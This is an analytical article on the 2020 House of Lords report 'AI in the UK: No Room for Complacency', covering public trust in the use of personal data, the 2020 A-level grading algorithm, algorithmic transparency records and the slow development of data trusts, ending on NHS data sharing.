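# Public trust and personal data in the Lords report "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" (2020)

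## What did the Lords report say about the public and its personal data?

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* examines how far the government had acted on a 2018 House of Lords inquiry into artificial intelligence. The Liaison Committee of the Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published the report on 18 December 2020 as HL Paper 196. It covers jobs, ethics, regulation and autonomous weapons, all fairly briefly. The committee thought the government should explain to people how AI uses their personal data (information that could identify a living person) instead of leaving them to work it out for themselves.

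### The 2018 inquiry and its follow-up

In June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. In April 2018 the committee published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, which made many recommendations, mostly to ministers. The government replied that June in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and the Lords held a debate. The law firm CMS explains in its commentary *AI in the UK* that a special inquiry committee dissolves once it has agreed its report, so no specialist committee remained to check what ministers did next. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other investigative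 committees, took on this task. Until then it had done such checks by letter.

In July 2019 the Liaison Committee proposed a stronger form of follow-up, in which it would pick former inquiries case by case, take fresh evidence on their recommendations and publish a report. The AI inquiry was the first to be followed up this way, according to the launch notice in WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). The old method of writing to the minister still came first. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists a letter to the responsible minister on 27 February 2020 and the reply on 16 September, more than six months later.

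The House of Lords Liaison Committee held the hearings for the report by video link on a single morning, 14 October 2020. Its official meeting page, *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), lists nine witnesses in three sessions. The first witnesses were three academics: Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton and co-author of the Hall-Pesenti Review, the 2017 independent review of the UK's AI industry; Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford; and Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist. The next were Simon McDougall, deputy head of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI; and Roger Taylor, chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on the ethics of data and AI. The last were two ministers,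 Amanda Solloway for science and Caroline Dinenage for digital and culture, and a government official, Lorna Gratton.

Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, explained at the end of the morning that Clement-Jones and his former colleagues would draft the report and the Liaison Committee would then agree it. So the people who had made the 2018 recommendations were also judging progress on them. The Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Rock, both members of the 2018 committee, sat on the board of the CDEI, one of the bodies under discussion, and declared it. Hall sat on another of them, the AI Council, which was the independent expert group advising the government on AI. None of this makes the conclusions wrong, but it may help explain how much the Liaison Committee asked of both bodies.

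### Conclusions 19 to 21

The committee dealt with public understanding in three numbered conclusions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport reprinted them in full before answering them in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The committee's argument starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which had made people rely more on technology and had shown both what data could do and what could go wrong with it. The committee therefore held in conclusion 19 that it was no longer enough to expect people to learn passively about AI and the use of their data, and that someone had to take active steps to explain. The conclusions don't define "passively", but it presumably means learning from privacy notices, headlines and using the products. Conclusion 19 doesn't say who should do the explaining, but in conclusion 20 the committee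 wrote that the government "must lead the way". UK Parliament's press release *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) combined the two conclusions and gave the government the duty to explain.

Wooldridge explained the link between AI and personal data in the first session of the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). He said that current AI techniques need data about a person to work with that person. Companies therefore have a motive to gather data even if they never intend to sell it. He called data and privacy the number one risk.

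The committee wanted a better-informed public because it thought AI could not be adopted more widely without greater understanding, and because it wanted people to be able to challenge any organisation that deploys AI unethically. On adoption, McDougall told the second session, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript, that people who feel uneasy about handing data to a new service go back to traditional channels and established companies, which he thought bad for competition and innovation. On the need for challenge, Susskind said that thirty or forty years ago AI systems often followed explicit rules copied from human reasoning, so it was easy to see why a system had produced a particular diagnosis or parole decision. He said today's systems are far more opaque, and he wanted the people they affect to have the means to scrutinise them.

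These purposes can conflict. Someone who learns exactly what a company does with her browsing history may stop dealing with that company, and if it is behaving badly, the committee would have to count that as a success. The committee seems to have thought that an informed public would reject mostly the bad uses of data and support the good ones more firmly. That is plausible, but it depends on people being able to tell good uses from bad, which may be why the committee insisted, in conclusion 20, that people are more sophisticated about this than the government gives them credit for.

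Kind's evidence fits poorly with the emphasis on explaining. She said that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's public deliberation work, members of the public report "time and time again" that their trust in a technology depends on oversight from outside the organisation that runs it. She also complained that developers were in effect testing unfinished systems on the public, and wanted some check on quality before deployment. If she is right, explanation alone will do little to build trust. People who are told clearly that nobody outside the company inspects a system would be better informed, but would reasonably trust it less. The committee partly addressed her point in conclusion 21, which asked the AI Council to ensure that developers build systems in a trustworthy manner, a strange job for a group whose function was to advise ministers.

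Taylor said that for its work on microtargeting (the use of data about individuals to decide which messages each of them sees online), the CDEI brought groups of people together, explained how it worked, and only then asked what they found acceptable. He also said that when organisations are unclear about how they use data and protect privacy, public debate becomes confused, and developers lose confidence and become risk-averse. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the 2018 committee, also discussed public involvement when the Lords finally debated the report in May 2022 (Hansard, 2022). He credited Baroness Warnock's commission on IVF, decades earlier, with winning public acceptance for something that might have terrified people, and contrasted it with genetically modified food, where he thought nobody had involved the public in the debate. His examples suggest that active explanation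 requires involving the public in the debate, which a leaflet or a website would hardly do.

The committee also wanted faster work on data trusts, independent bodies that decide, under a binding duty, who may use and share other organisations' data for an agreed purpose. It wanted the government to take immediate steps to appoint a Chief Data Officer, who would be responsible for the safe and principled use of data across the public service and would champion AI there. It wanted ministers to listen to the AI Council, as Hall, speaking as a member, had asked that October in almost the same words. It also asked for its work on safeguards to appear in the National Data Strategy, the government's 2020 plan for using data in the economy and public services.

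### What the government answered

Ministers answered questions about public understanding twice, in person before the report and in writing after it. At the end of the second session, Clement-Jones suggested that Lord Hollick combine public understanding and public trust in a single question to them. Hollick did so, asking what would build trust at a time when fighting the pandemic required a lot of private personal information.

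Dinenage replied, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript of the third session, that some AI had "slightly crept into our lives". She said people use voice assistants and unlock their phones with their faces without a thought, yet are deeply suspicious of other parts of AI, with "no rhyme or reason" to which parts they embrace. She wanted people to understand AI's powers, limits and risks, and hoped it would gain the kind of acceptance that stem cell research had won in the UK. She described government efforts that included an AI Council working group on getting the narrative about AI right, the National Data Strategy, and the Department for Education's online skills toolkit, which would soon add free beginner and intermediate AI courses. Solloway stressed responsibility and communication. Gratton said that transparency was key, and that people would have more confidence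 if they knew how data protection and equality law already helped them.

Of these measures, only the two courses were new, and they had not yet started. The working group, the toolkit and the laws already existed. Nobody on the government side responded to Hollick's point about pandemic data. The courses also did not match what the committee went on to ask for. People can learn roughly how machine learning works from a free course, but they will not learn what a government department does with their records, and the course reaches only those who sign up.

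In the written reply of February 2021, DCMS agreed that public trust was critically important. It said that trust required both the right legal and regulatory environment and a society whose members are informed and able to take active decisions about AI, including about the use of data "about them and those around them". To show its commitment, the department cited the National Data Strategy's aim that members of the public should become "responsible data citizens". It also described *Data About Us*, a study by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit body, with the Royal Society of Arts and the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and quoted the AI Council's newly published roadmap on opening up public sector data.

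The phrase "responsible data citizens" is an odd answer to the committee, because the Lords had asked the government to explain to the public how AI uses their personal data, and the government instead described what citizens should become. A charitable reading is possible, since people need information to be responsible data citizens, and the department did say they should have it. But the reply includes no commitment to provide the explanation, by any date or through any channel.

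The government's response does contain commitments on other matters. DCMS promised to publish research on the barriers that keep data from circulating in the economy, and it was already running a new £2.6 million project on sharing data to detect online harms. Two later passages come closest to an answer on explanation. In the section on ethics, the department said that the Government Digital Service would "explore" a mechanism for more transparency about algorithms that help make decisions in the public sector. In the section on regulation, it set out plans for an online media literacy strategy that would help people manage their privacy settings. Clement-Jones was not satisfied, and argued in May 2022 (Hansard) that the government's approach to digital literacy needed to reach well beyond digital media.

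### Is the public more sophisticated than government assumes?

The committee's remark about public sophistication is an empirical claim, but testing it requires separating two meanings of "understanding". The word can mean knowing how organisations use data or having consistent views about how they should use it. A person may not know which companies buy location data and still believe, firmly and consistently, that nobody should sell hers without asking. In conclusion 20 the committee was mostly talking about views, since its wording concerns where data can and should be used, and where it should not.

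Some of the more telling evidence on public knowledge is in the government's own reply. According to DCMS, the ODI and its partners found in *Data About Us* that people lacked the words to describe which uses of data worried them and which they were comfortable with. The researchers proposed adding "behavioural" data (browsing history, social media likes) and "societal" data (such as the census) to the familiar categories of "personal" and "sensitive". The study was ethnographic, based on close observation of how people live and talk, so it can identify a difficulty but cannot show how many people share it. The finding is evidence against public knowledge, but it does not contradict the committee's claim about public judgment, because people can have these feelings without having the words for them.

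Broad polls from the time are of limited help. In its quarterly tracker for June 2020, BEIS (2020) found that 28% of people were positive about AI and 20% were negative. CMS reports that another 44% were neither positive nor negative and 8% did not know, so about half the public leaned neither way. They may have known little about AI, or they may equally have been responding sensibly to a question that groups cancer screening with chatbots and police cameras. No single question about "AI" can show which explanation is right.

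The CDEI's own research asked about data in particular settings. Its *COVID-19 repository and public attitudes retrospective* describes a longitudinal survey, commissioned between June and December 2020, of a representative sample of over 12,000 people on the use of AI and data in the response to Covid-19. The government's advisers were therefore surveying the public in the same months that the Lords were accusing the government of underrating it. The first wave of a regular survey, the *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey*, followed in December 2021. It included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented scenarios that differ in several features at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Some features strongly influenced whether people would share their data, as one would expect if people weigh the circumstances rather than simply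 trust or distrust. The researchers also found that opinions followed the news. The negative stories people recalled were about breaches and misuse, which matched their fears about security, and the positive ones were about the reporting of and response to Covid-19. Views that follow the news may be coherent, but they are weak evidence of independent knowledge about routine data use, which is seldom reported.

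The tracker's fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, was published in December 2024 by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the CDEI. Its findings on people with very low digital familiarity are probably the best test of the distinction between knowledge and views, since one would expect this group to know least. The vast majority of them were worried about data security and management, and their trust in organisations to keep their data safe had declined, especially in social media and big technology companies. They worried about unauthorised sale of personal data, weak security and having too little control. They also recognised that AI benefits society but were less likely to expect any benefit for themselves. That they drew this distinction shows they had clear views, even if they knew little about the technology.

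Later surveys fit this picture. In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen surveyed adults for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, using a panel recruited by random sampling, which avoids the bias of volunteer panels. The researchers built the study around specific uses of AI because, as NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains, perceptions vary by application. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* analysed an Ipsos panel survey of 3,727 UK adults from May and June 2025. It found people more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk, and more comfortable when there were safeguards, including data security, human oversight and explanations of AI-driven decisions. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster and treats the result as a guide to winning people over. But people's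 views do appear to depend on what a use is for and who is checking it, which is much the same pattern that Kind had reported from deliberation work in 2020 and is hard to reconcile with Dinenage's "no rhyme or reason".

The committee was probably right about people's views, but the evidence on their knowledge is weaker and less favourable. It is hard to tell whether that knowledge has improved since 2020, because the surveys used different questions and samples. The newest official survey, the first Public Engagement Survey from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), will not settle this soon. It ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and took over the official statistics on digital inclusion and skills, but DSIT warns against comparing its figures directly with those from the previous survey.

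The committee's other empirical claim, that AI cannot spread widely without greater public understanding, has held up less well. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that Britons have concerns about AI, especially over privacy and trust, but that half of them use it every week. When people can choose whether to use a product, such as a chatbot, understanding and even trust seem to matter less to adoption than the Lords supposed. But people have far less say when a hospital or benefits office applies AI to records it already holds about them. In those cases, the committee's other reason for explaining AI, that people should be able to object, does not depend on how many people use it at home.

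## What did the pandemic and the 2020 exam algorithm show about trust?

In August 2020, four months before the Lords report came out, a formula set about 82% of grades in England for A levels, the exams most university applicants take at 18. Pupils could not opt out. The government had cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March because of Covid-19, and it wanted each pupil to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) is the exams regulator's own account of how it tried to estimate those grades.

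### How the formula worked

Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil in every subject and ranked the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting results. It thought the grades were too generous. Using them would have raised the share of A-level grades at A* (the top grade) from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual's main worry was that some schools had been more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would lose out. For most classes, it therefore ignored the teachers' grades and kept only the rankings.

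Ofqual then predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject:

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's pupils in recent years who got a particular grade or higher. The term q is the share of this year's pupils expected to reach that grade based on their results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, and p is the same expectation for the school's past pupils. Ofqual calculated these expectations by dividing pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and counting how earlier pupils in each band had done in the subject. In its illustration, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth. The term r is the proportion of pupils with matched GCSE results, using this year's figure or the past one, whichever is lower. If there are no matches, r is zero and the prediction is the school's old results.

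Suppose 20% of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A or above. Based on GCSE results, the expected figures are 15% for this year's pupils and 12% for the past ones, and 80% of pupils have matched results. The prediction is 20 + 0.8 × (15 − 12), or 22.4%. In a class of 25 that is 5.6 pupils, which rounds to six. The top six on the teacher's list get an A or better, and the seventh does not, whatever grade her teacher gave her. The school's past pupils also did better than expected (20% against 12%), and the formula assumes this year's pupils will too, just as it would carry forward a record of doing worse than expected.

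Exam boards then spread the pupils along an artificial mark scale by rank and set the grade boundaries so that national results matched the predictions. This could raise or lower the grade of a pupil close to a boundary without anyone looking at her work.

Her own achievement therefore counted almost entirely through her place in the ranking. Ofqual said that a pupil's own GCSEs did not dictate her grade, since they only fed into the estimate for the whole class. In its worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had got a U (ungraded, in effect a fail). The formula predicted that 96.9% of this year's 35 pupils would pass, so after rounding, the pupil in 35th place got a U. By the same rounding, the top pupil in a class of 25 could get an A* only if the formula predicted A*s for at least 2% of the class. A school with no recent A*s could reach that only if this year's pupils had stronger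 GCSE results than past pupils.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a handful of past results is a poor guide to new ones. It used only the teachers' grades for classes smaller than 5, only the formula for classes larger than 15, and a mix of the two in between. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the past entry, an average that leans towards the smaller number. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 in the past data had a class size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula for 70%. On 2019 figures, 18.5% of A-level entries came from classes of size 15 or less.

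Ofqual's staff chose every step of the exam algorithm, so it was not machine learning. A person with the right tables could do the calculations on paper.

### Results day and the reversal

Pupils got their A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 36% of grades were one grade below the teacher's assessment, and about 3% were two grades below. National results were still slightly better than the year before, with the share of grades at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points.

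Part of that rise came from small classes, where pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. Ofqual had foreseen this and considered marking larger classes down further to cancel out the effect. It decided that this would be worse, because pupils in large classes would then fall below even their statistical prediction. That choice is defensible, but it left an advantage with pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools. Pupils at large state schools and sixth-form colleges mostly got the grades the formula produced. The pupils worst affected were those near the top of an unusually good class in a school with a weak record.

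Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. It also reported that in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects it tested, the model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real 2019 result. Neither finding really answers the complaint. A test for bias compares group averages, which can stay the same while a strong pupil loses a grade because of earlier pupils' results. An error of one grade also matters, because a single grade often decides a university place. The admissions service UCAS said that first-choice universities had rejected 15,000 pupils because of the calculated grades. The accuracy test was also easier than the real task, because schools had never submitted rankings before and Ofqual had to assume perfect ones.

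The algorithm's grades lasted four days. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award teachers' grades to 17 August. Each pupil kept the higher of the two grades, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) found that schools with lower past results had the largest rise in average grades under teachers' grades. The formula may have been giving those schools' pupils grades that were too low, or their teachers may have been the most optimistic. Without exams, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

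### What peers and witnesses said about it

The Liaison Committee did not mention the exam results in its numbered conclusions and discussed the pandemic there only in general terms. The direct criticism came from individual peers and one witness.

On 9 September 2020, according to Hansard (2020), Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the "A-level algorithm fiasco" had hugely damaged trust in government use of AI. He asked how ministers would restore it, and whether they would put the CDEI on a statutory footing and set up a proper mechanism for ethical compliance across government services. Baroness Barran, the minister, agreed that trust was vital and pointed to the new National Data Strategy. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, cited two other failures: the endless delays to the contact-tracing app, and a visa system biased towards white applicants, which the Home Office had scrapped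 ahead of a court challenge. He asked what lessons the government had learned.

Barran replied that AI works best when it combines data with human moderation. This is a slightly odd lesson to draw from the exams, because the process already involved a good deal of human judgment. Teachers ranked their students, but outside small classes they had no say over how many good grades were available, and ranking more carefully could not fix that.

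Carly Kind gave a better diagnosis, telling the House of Lords Liaison Committee that there are many ways to define fairness and that the A-level results had shown it. Ofqual wanted a grade to mean the same in 2020 as in 2019, and the same at every school. Pupils thought a fair grade was one that reflected their own work. With no exam papers to mark, Ofqual could not satisfy everyone. The reversal gave pupils more of what they wanted but made grades less comparable across years and schools. Somebody had to choose between these kinds of fairness, and Kind thought the whole of society should be part of that conversation.

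Roger Taylor, who gave evidence alongside her as chair of the CDEI, also chaired Ofqual, which had just lost public trust over the exams. No peer asked him about the exams, and he did not bring them up, so the committee missed a chance to question the person best placed to explain what had gone wrong. Clement-Jones wanted to strengthen the CDEI to restore trust, and the fact that it shared a chair with Ofqual isn't an argument against making it a statutory body.

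The episode also poses a problem for the committee's emphasis on explaining. Susskind had contrasted today's opaque systems with older ones that followed explicit rules, and Ofqual's formula was of the older kind. Ofqual chose it partly because it was easy to explain. Pupils could find out exactly why they had got their grades, and many were angrier for knowing. But Ofqual published the full technical account only on results day, too late for anyone to object before grades were issued. The Royal Statistical Society had earlier offered expert help, then withdrew the offer over the non-disclosure agreement its members would have had to sign. An explanation in May, with outsiders free to criticise it, might have done some good, but by August explaining the formula mostly showed people what they were angry about.

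### Personal data in the pandemic

The hearings that October dealt at greater length with other uses of data during the pandemic. Susskind told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that a "do what it takes" mentality had taken hold at the start. He said technology companies around the world had been given wide discretion to collect smartphone data, bank statements and CCTV footage, which would have been unimaginable months before. He did not think this was necessarily bad, since the moment required it, but he was troubled that the public debate about privacy had faded at the same time. He wanted companies and states reined back once the pandemic ended.

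Susskind gave no British examples, and Simon McDougall, who led the ICO's work on Covid, gave a calmer account. He told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the organisations he dealt with were well aware of privacy risks, often needed help with them, and managed well. Both accounts can be true, because organisations that talk to the regulator are probably more careful than those that don't, and Susskind was mostly worried about what would happen to the new powers afterwards, which nobody could observe in October 2020.

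McDougall also said that he had seen a lot of data use in the pandemic but no machine learning. His examples were data on shielded people (those at high risk from the virus), the contact-tracing app and the customer logs that businesses kept. The virus was new, so there was little data to train a system on, and in a crisis people fall back on methods they know. He thought AI might become more prominent over the next six months.

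Barran's account to the Lords a month earlier sounds quite different, because she listed the identification of people who needed to shield among the successes of "AI and big data". The two accounts may describe the same work and differ only in what they call it. Her other main example, using AI to predict the virus's molecular structure, doesn't depend on anyone's bank statements or location.

The label "AI" matters for the committee's recommendations. According to *UK House of Lords AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, the committee feared that public understanding and "the ability to give informed consent" could be left behind as AI spread. In Conclusion 19, the committee accordingly asks for an explanation of how AI uses personal data. A government could meet that request literally without explaining the exam formula or most of what McDougall had seen. The committee's request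 in Conclusion 20, that ministers explain how data is being used, is more useful because it isn't limited to AI. Consent would have been little help to the exam pupils anyway, since a pupil who refused the formula would have needed another way to get a grade.

### Privacy against the public good

The Bishop of Oxford asked the second panel whether the UK had the right balance between individual privacy and the public good. Kind rejected the question, telling the House of Lords Liaison Committee that people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's deliberation research did not see a choice between the two. They had been happy for the pandemic response to use their data, and had also wanted guarantees of their rights. She also cited a round table with the Royal Society on data sharing during Covid. Participants complained of missing data, incompatible systems, cultural gaps and a lack of political will,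 but did not generally blame privacy protections or the GDPR, the main data protection law.

She thought the real conflict was between privacy and the public good on one side and private gain on the other. Researchers studying false claims about Covid, for example, could not get the data they needed from the online platforms. A few companies, most of them American, hold most of the data about what people do and buy, and they use it for profit.

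Taylor agreed with much of this but said that there was a real trade-off between privacy and the use of data. In his view, privacy was one of several reasons why the public sector made poor use of its data, along with fear, uncertainty and many overlapping legal duties. Better ways of controlling access, such as data trusts, could greatly reduce the conflict but not eliminate it. He thought it damaging to suggest otherwise, because privacy campaigners would rightly point out that it was untrue and public trust was already fragile.

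Taylor is right on the narrow point. Kind's deliberation research shows that people want both useful data and privacy, but not that they can always have both. A health dataset with exact ages and postcodes is more useful to a researcher than one with broad age groups and regions, but it also makes individuals easier to identify. Kind's round table is better evidence, but it shows that other obstacles came first. Once the systems are compatible and the political will is there, privacy might well become the remaining obstacle.

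Kind's position, though, is the better guide to what to do in 2020. If hospitals can't share data because their systems are incompatible, weakening privacy law will achieve very little and may reduce trust. Taylor's claim that the public cares more about benefits than about privacy protection was also rather loose, since he said research had shown it repeatedly but didn't name any. In practice the two wanted similar things and disagreed largely about how candid to be with the public about the remaining risk.

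The exam results fit neither side's view. Ofqual, a public body, lost trust because of what it decided using ordinary school records, though its purpose was one most people would call a public good. Hardly anybody complained that it had seen data it shouldn't have.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

In February 2021 the government promised to explore more transparency about algorithms in the public sector, though it did not refer to the exams. This led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published that November by the CDEI and the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a new unit leading digital and data work across government. The standard is a template in which a public body describes what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and what part people play in the decision. Completed records go on a public website. The template covers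 simple statistical tools as well as machine learning, so a formula like Ofqual's could have had a record.

Use of the standard was voluntary at first. In May 2022 Clement-Jones was still telling the Lords that trust was a major issue, according to Hansard. The same year another Lords committee, on justice and home affairs, called for a mandatory register of public-sector algorithms, with penalties for bodies that refused to comply, as Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice system* reports. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard a requirement for central departments. The requirement also covers some of their agencies, but not councils or police forces. That is a large gap, given that Kind had told the Liaison Committee in 2020 that local authorities lacked the support and guidance to use such systems ethically.

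Even departments were slow to publish records. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found that the website held only 33 in January 2025, more than three years after the standard appeared. The committee concluded that slow progress on transparency and on standards for AI was jeopardising public trust. Thirty-three records is very few for the whole of central government, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tools should have had one. In a National Audit Office survey that the committee cites, 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI, but use was still low, and some of the pilots may not have needed a record.

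A record lets a journalist or a claimant find out that a tool exists and ask questions about it, which is useful, but it doesn't require anyone outside the department to check the tool before it is used on people. The Committee of Public Accounts seems to have recognised this, because it asked about checks as well as records. It gave DSIT six months, until about September 2025, to explain in writing how far departments were complying with the standard, what DSIT would do about public concern over sensitive data, and how tighter spending controls would keep high-risk AI safe.

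## Could data trusts make the sharing of NHS and other data trustworthy?

A data trust separates holding data from deciding who may use it. Suppose two hospitals hold blood-test results, and a company wants to use them to train a system that predicts kidney failure. Ordinarily, each hospital negotiates with the company separately, and a hospital that wants the finished product has a reason to agree. If the hospitals set up a data trust, they keep the results but let an independent body decide whether the company may use them, for what purpose and on what conditions.

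Solloway (2020), the science minister, described how data trusts work in a letter to Lord McFall in August 2020. Trustees take on a legally binding duty to ensure that the data benefits a particular group of people and organisations, as well as others affected by its use. To keep the trustees independent, the founders can exclude data holders and users from decisions, or include them but prevent them from dominating.

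The duty is vague because the "particular group" could be the patients, the hospitals or the company. A patient may care most about not being identified, while the company wants detailed records at a low price. Whoever writes the founding documents chooses the beneficiaries, so a data trust could be fully independent and still mainly serve someone other than the people the data is about.

Kieron O'Hara argued in a paper for the Web Science Institute that a data trust works within data protection law and adds ethical and practical support for trustworthy processing. Trustees must still follow that law, but they can also refuse uses of data that it allows.

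### From the Hall-Pesenti Review to the pilots

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) begins with a programme to develop data trusts, described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements", to let organisations with data exchange it securely with those developing AI. In a passage quoted by Out-Law News, the legal news service of Pinsent Masons, Hall and Pesenti wrote that these trusts were "not a legal entity or institution" but a set of relationships under a repeatable framework. This is close to standard paperwork for data deals. It might have saved small companies a lot of negotiation, but it gave the people whom the data described no particular role.

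The Select Committee objected to this in 2018, saying that individuals would have no way to make their views heard or shape a trust's decisions. It recommended regular consultation, personal data representatives or some other form of representation. Some witnesses had imagined data trusts as co-operative bodies that people could choose to join and help govern. The committee's text attributes that idea to the Hall-Pesenti Review, but its footnote cites the witnesses, and the objection makes sense only if the idea came from them.

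Later that year the Open Data Institute worked with the Office for AI and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, to assess the idea. The institute came to define a data trust as a legal structure for independent stewardship of data, nearly the reverse of Hall and Pesenti's wording. The government funded three pilots in early 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich.

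In the wildlife pilot, the ODI worked with WILDLABS, a network of conservationists and technologists. Conservation groups hold photographs and sound recordings of wild animals, which developers could use to train software that recognises a species in the field or helps a border officer identify a smuggled animal. A useful training set needs material from many groups, but they have good reason to be careful about sharing it, because a photograph with a location can lead a poacher to the animal. A data trust could decide who gets which recordings, so that each group would not have to vet every developer. The pilot explored how such a trust might work but did not result in a working one. Solloway told the Lords that the work had "focussed on scoping and co-designing a data trust".

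None of the pilots dealt with medical records. They could show whether organisations were interested in sharing data this way, but not whether patients would trust the result.

### Why a data trust is not a trust

The lawyers who worked on the pilots concluded that trust law was not an appropriate structure for data trusts. Solloway reported this without giving their reasons. One difficulty is that a trust in English law needs property for the trustees to hold, and the courts have generally been unwilling to treat information as property.

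The lawyers suggested that a company or a set of contracts could impose the same obligations. A more complex data trust, especially one whose members and purpose change, would be more likely to need a company. That seems right, since a company can admit a new hospital and carry on, while a group bound by contracts may have to renegotiate them.

Patients may lose legal protection, though, if a data trust is set up as a company or by contract. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a bad trustee to court, but company directors owe their duties to the company, and a contract normally gives rights only to its parties. The founders of a data trust can give patients enforceable rights, but they don't have to. The Select Committee's complaint about people having no voice therefore applies to the new legal forms too.

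### The call for faster progress

In October 2020 Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers whether they wanted to build on the pilots as part of the government's AI strategy. Dinenage told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that ministers had been pleased with the initial work and were now "very happy to see ODI taking forward the work". She added that businesses are wary of sharing confidential data with competitors. Solloway had written in her letter that the government was still funding the ODI's work, but neither minister offered a plan to set up a data trust.

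The Liaison Committee responded that December by asking for faster work on safeguards such as data trusts, in case technology outpaced them. In conclusion 21 it asked the government to develop and deploy data trusts "as envisaged in the Hall-Pesenti Review". The wording was unfortunate because the Select Committee, whose former members drafted the 2020 report, had criticised exactly that version for giving individuals no voice, and the ODI had since moved to a different one. The Liaison Committee probably meant the general idea, but read literally, it was asking for frameworks and agreements, which a minister could provide without creating any independent trustees.

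DCMS replied in February 2021, mostly by listing other organisations' work, and gave no date for a working data trust. The ODI had revisited its definition, which now referred to "fiduciary" stewardship (a duty to put the beneficiaries' interests first), and had reported on further pilots in September 2020. The AI Council's data working group was developing a repeatable legal framework with the Ada Lovelace Institute and was about to publish its findings. The £2.6 million online harms project would model how data trusts could help.

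The report by the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, published in March 2021, compared data trusts, data co-operatives, and corporate and contractual arrangements, and did not settle on one model for every case. It also took trust law more seriously than the pilots' lawyers had. People would place their legal rights over data in a trust, rather than the data itself, and a trustee would exercise those rights on their collective behalf. These would include the right to obtain a copy of the data or have it erased. Such a trust would start from the people whom the data describes, as the witnesses of 2018 had wanted. It would also depend on large numbers of them signing up, and on rights designed for individuals working when a trustee exercises them for many people at once.

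Ministers remained encouraging about data trusts. In May 2022 the minister told the Lords that they were already appearing, according to *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The examples were all pilots, some from the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge on health and community data and others led by the ODI. In January 2024, more than six years after the review had made data trusts its first recommendation, Julia Lopez, then a minister at DSIT, wrote that they and similar bodies had "an important role to play", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2024).

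No independent data trust of the kind Solloway described decides on access to a major national dataset in the UK. The closest example is UK Biobank, which predates the idea. This charity, set up as a company, recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and decides which researchers may use their health data. It shows that the corporate form can work at scale. But it collects and holds the data itself, and everyone in it agreed to take part, whereas most patients' details are in NHS systems because they went to see a doctor.

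### NHS records, the hardest case

A deal between the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and Google's AI company DeepMind caused widespread concern in 2018. (An NHS trust runs hospitals or other services and is unrelated to data trusts.) The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app to detect acute kidney injury. The ICO found that the hospital had failed to comply with data protection law, National Health Executive reports, and the National Data Guardian, who speaks for patients on the use of their data, said that the sharing had an "inappropriate legal basis".

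The deal raised questions about money as well as privacy. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, warned the Select Committee that the NHS could give unique data away to AI companies, which would then hold the NHS "to ransom" when selling back the resulting systems. In a Lords debate that September, a peer complained of "barter deals" between individual trusts and companies (Parallel Parliament, 2018). A hospital negotiating alone is badly placed to know what its data is worth, particularly if the company it is negotiating with is one of the few able to value it.

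Digital Health (2018) reported that the Select Committee wanted a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018. The committee also recommended making public data available to AI developers wherever appropriate, taking account of its commercial value, and expected data trusts to play an important part. The ICO would help public bodies estimate what their data was worth and would gain powers to review significant deals.

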